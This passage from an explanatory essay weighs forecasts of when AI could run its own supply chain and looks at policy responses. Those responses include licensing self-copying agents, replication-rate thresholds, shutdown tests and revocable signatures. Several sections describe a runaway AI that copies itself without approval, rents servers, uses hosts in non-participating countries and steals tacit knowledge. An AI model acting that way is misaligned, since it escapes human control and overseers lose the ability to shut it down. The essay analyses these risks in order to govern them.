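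This pressure applies mainly to systems that people build and command. Generals want weapons that obey them, as Boudry has argued, so they would support efforts to hunt down a runaway AI. But an army that automated its supply factories to keep up with an enemy could help create a self-sufficient industry without meaning to.

### What the United States and China want

In late 2026, the US government intervenes in particular cases but rejects general limits. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a series of decisions about individual companies without clear rules. The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. In August it reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The Center considers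 the framework voluntary only in name.

In September, the leaders of AI companies signed an agreement at the White House that commits the companies to independent auditors. President Donald Trump called the agreement "morally binding". But the companies keep considerable control over what the auditors see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

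Trump does not want to slow AI down. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That lead may be much smaller, since Raschka estimated in December that the best Chinese open-weight model was three months behind the best public closed ones. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but also said people had to watch it carefully.

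Xi talks more about control. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But China is trying to build its own advanced chips, and its army wants to use AI to speed up military decisions. Neither government has offered to limit how fast it automates its factories.

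They have agreed on two narrower things. The September summit produced a plan for a channel to communicate about AI incidents. In Shenzhen, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes that promise. The promise would still allow an army to automate everything that makes and delivers its weapons, as long as a person gave the order to use them.

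The channel could save time if a runaway AI crossed a border, but only if both sides agree on what counts as an incident and who answers calls. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Some American politicians want to go much further, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Wang doubted that people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Wang had argued against a moratorium the year before.

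### Licensing AI copies

A narrower rule would restrict AI systems that can copy themselves and leave other AI development alone. Even Boudry, who thinks the danger is distant, supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so such a rule might be easier to agree on than a pause.

Rana and Singh want regulators to check whether a whole agent system, however modest its abilities, meets the conditions for evolution and can reach web browsers, cloud servers or robots. Developers of high-impact agents would have to keep records of each version's ancestry. They could release an agent only if it couldn't rent servers or deploy itself without supervision, and only after it had passed shutdown tests set in advance.

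Most of these are yes-or-no rules, although Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds. One could be set on *R*, the average number of working copies that each copy makes without anyone's approval. If *R* is below one, the line eventually dies out. In that case, the formula for the lunar factory's list of missing parts gives the line's average total size, which is ten copies if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above one, the population can keep growing until it runs out of money or machines. A regulator might therefore set the limit well below one.

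But *R* depends on the world as well as the agent. Suppose an agent can afford half a copy per generation. If its earnings stay the same while the cost of running it falls 13-fold a year, it can afford a whole copy after about three months. A certificate issued in January could be wrong by May, even if the agent hadn't changed.

American regulators would also need legal power to require the test. The June executive order behind the voluntary framework did not create mandatory licensing, and Just Security explains that a president can't impose it without authority from an existing or new act of Congress. Passing a new law could easily take longer than developing several generations of models.

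Enforcement would be even harder, because somebody who released a self-copying agent on purpose wouldn't apply for a licence. Rana and Singh's proposal for signed, revocable versions could help if hosting companies took part. The developer would cryptographically sign each approved version, and hosts would check the signature before running the agent. If the agent misbehaved, the developer or regulator would revoke the signature, and every participating host would refuse to run it. This could work even after the developer had lost control of the agent.

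Signatures would not stop companies from building a self-sufficient industry, since those companies would have valid ones. They also would not stop an independent AI from using private computers, or hosts in countries that ignored the system. But the AI would have to spend longer looking for each new machine, which would slow its growth and the spread of any better variant.

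## How long do forecasters think self-sufficiency will take?

Forecasts of when an industry could first run without people differ by decades. That date would matter to a government choosing how long a ban on full automation should last. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years and might come within five. In a debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

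Cotra and Lee disagree most about the coming decade. If the probability in their forecasts is spread evenly within each period, Cotra's gives at least a 6.7% chance of self-sufficiency in each year of that decade. Lee's gives at most 0.5% a year for two decades, then about 2% a year until the mid-2070s.

### Robot minds or robot bodies

Lee is cautious because he has watched simple robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed more engineering to be reliable, that people still had to maintain them, and that profit margins were thin. He adds that Waymo's software already handled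 99% of situations ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

Cotra replies that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She thinks the main reason they aren't useful is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If she's right, better software could make a whole fleet useful at once.

Lee thinks robot bodies fall short too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could combine other kinds of sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for what cameras can't do that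 an eye can.

Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with poor hands, perhaps after people fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. His stronger objection is about durability. A prototype might cost $1 million, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

To estimate roughly how much durability matters, suppose production starts at 10,000 humanoids a year and doubles every year. Factories would make 100 million in about 13 years, within the 10 to 20 years Lee expects. If every robot were beyond repair after a year, half of all those built would be working at any time, and reaching a workforce of 100 million would take one more year. If every robot lasted only a week, one in 75 would be working, and reaching that workforce would take just over six more years. Factories would also have to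 build 75 times as many robots for the same workforce, which no company could afford. Robots therefore have to last much longer than Lee's prototype, though not as long as people.

### The last 1% of the work

Lee expects companies to rely mostly on specialised machines, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid. People would still bring boxes to the robots, repair them and unload self-driving trucks. Companies would automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest and expand production. If machines did 99% of the work and output grew 100-fold, the industry would need as many people as before.

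Collier raised the related problem that chips and power plants depend on thousands of components, and companies may have little reason to automate the production of an obscure one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps. She points out that programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time because developers trained it on a very broad range of material. She thinks robots will learn physical tasks in the same way. The analogy has a weakness, because developers could train language models on the text of the internet, and nobody has a comparable record of manual work.

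The two also disagree about how many people an AI population would need just before self-sufficiency, and neither had survey data to draw on. Cotra can imagine millions of robots with only a few thousand people doing odd jobs. Lee thinks those jobs are too scattered for so few people to do. He first guessed tens of millions, then said he didn't know whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

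### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Some of what chip workers know is tacit, meaning they haven't written it down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular defect.

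Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still at work, since automating those jobs would be profitable. She adds that AI might learn efficiently enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether automating factories would be profitable. A factory without staff would save on salaries, but he doubted that it would run much faster, and he assumed that machines already did most of the routine tasks. Cotra answered that the profit would come from having more factories. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC is already expanding more slowly than AI companies want, and Collier noted that the United States lacks people trained to staff new plants. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but wasn't sure that automation was the way to get them.

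Cotra's first reply is better than her second. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so ten experiments that each needed a finished chip would take two and a half years if an AI ran them one after another. It could run many at once, but it couldn't speed each one up much. Learning from the experts would be far quicker, and a company that automates on purpose can pay them to teach. An AI that had broken away from its owners would have to steal the knowledge or find experts willing to share it.

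### A route through biology

Robots may not be the only route to self-sufficiency. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory experiments until they had created tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might not need chip factories. In her January essay, she imagined that AI might eventually run inside something like a bacterium, which could copy itself within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

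Lee draws the opposite lesson from biology. A cut finger heals, and nobody knows how to manufacture anything that does the same. Aeroplanes beat birds in some ways, but engineers are far from building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. He accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but thinks it might take decades.

They disagree about how fast minds far better than ours could invent something entirely new, so neither can offer much evidence. This disagreement helps explain why their odds are so far apart. Cotra thinks nobody can justify a very low probability for this route, so it raises her forecast even if robots turn out worse than expected.

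### How quickly is AI research speeding up?

Both forecasts depend on how soon AI becomes capable enough, and events in 2026 have supported Cotra's view on that point. By March, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, she was reporting that AI had already begun to meet her January predictions.

AI now does part of the research that improves it. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents finish research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models.

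Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. OpenAI's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

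AI is much less reliable on real work than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, but Naam finds that the gap has been widening. An unattended chip factory would need a success rate far above 80%, so reliability on real work is a better guide to self-sufficiency than benchmark results.

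The best evidence that AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI.

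Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, and doubling compute as well makes it twice as fast. In this model, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's 80%, though it would still be adding noticeably to the pace.

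The change is even sharper in data from OpenAI, but its cause is less clear. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The models' log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the model behind the original ChatGPT at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and links scores below 0.8 to transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would take about eight months at the new rate and four and a half years at the old one.

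OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that two years of delayed research and larger training runs happened to arrive together. If so, the fast rate may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

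According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, AI research could keep accelerating by itself if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the quality of the algorithms. The better algorithms would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the cycle would continue. If each doubling of effort produced only 0.7 of a doubling in quality, the cycle would fade after about 3.3 doublings, or a tenfold rise in researchers. Past data don't show which case is right.

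People who think the cycle will continue expect an "intelligence explosion" lasting three to 12 months, followed by an industrial one. Those who doubt it expect both to build up over five to 20 years, as companies reinvest their profits in chips and robots. 80,000 Hours thinks a self-sustaining cycle is more likely than not, and that one is quite likely to start in the 2030s. Even the slower group expects a much faster build-up than Lee does.

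### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless somebody reformed them. They don't give a date for self-sufficiency.

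They also question how far AI has automated research. They see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The view builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argued that in many fields, use lags decades behind invention, and that safety is a major reason.

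Cotra expects a shorter delay in the industries that make AI. They sell little directly to consumers, face fewer rules than medicine, and already automate as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over the work itself. Her argument is convincing for software and chip design but weaker for power grids and mines, where accidents kill people and a company needs permits before it can build. A self-sufficient AI population would need power grids and mines too, so the timing would depend on the slowest of its essential industries.

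### Adding up the stages

Forecasts for separate stages can show why estimates differ by decades. For capable AI, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, predicts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In an early 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives a median of 2030 for robots running households by themselves. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations.

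The table counts from December 2026 and gives each stage in years.

| Stage | Fast view | Basis | Slow view | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI | 1.5 | Sourced date (AI Futures Project); assumes that AI good enough for coding is good enough for everything | 10 | Assumed; Lee wouldn't be surprised to see it sooner |
| Capable robots | 2 | Sourced date (Levine, Dwarkesh Podcast); assumes that household skills carry over to industry | 15 | Assumed; middle of Brooks's range, if robots need a new research idea |
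| Deployment across the supply chain | 2 | Sourced (Cotra) | 15 | Sourced (Lee); middle of his range |
| First doubling of energy output | 2.4 | Sourced (Binder) | 7 | Sourced (Binder) |
| **Total** | **7.9** | | **47** | |

Robots and deployment each account for 13 years of the 39-year difference, capable AI for 8.5 and energy for less than five. But in the slow column, robot research starts only once AI is ready. If both began now, the slow total would fall to 37 years, and deployment would be the largest single source of disagreement, at 13 years of the remaining 29-year difference.

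An AI population could become self-sufficient before it had doubled its energy supply. Without the last row, the fast total is 5.5 years, ending in mid-2032, more than three years before Cotra's ten years are up. If all three remaining stages took twice as long, the total would be 11 years, and her forecast would be slightly too short. Her forecast therefore allows for some delay, but not for a rollout as slow as Lee expects or for robots that need a fundamental breakthrough.

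A rapid rollout may be possible. 80,000 Hours suggests that if companies converted the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, they could produce 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. That would supply Lee's 100 million robots within about a year. But nobody would convert a car factory before there was a robot worth making in such numbers, and the robots would also need chips and motors.

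The two-year figure for deployment also relies on companies racing to automate themselves, so it doesn't apply to an AI that has broken away.

### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch over the next two to three years:

- Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics stopped improving, or if machines weren't taking over more of the work in chip and power production.
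- She would also like to know why robot hands are poor. If $100 million would buy an excellent one, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows.
- Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots became cheaper and easier to repair faster than he predicts. A rapid rise in their numbers would tell him he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.
- Lee would feel more confident in his forecast if robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, since that would suggest people remained essential.

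If specialised machines took over most of a chip factory, that might not change either's view. Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would see the pattern he predicted, with people still doing the final 1%. To find out who was right, somebody would have to count the people the AI industry can't do without, as Cotra has asked, and repeat the count every year.
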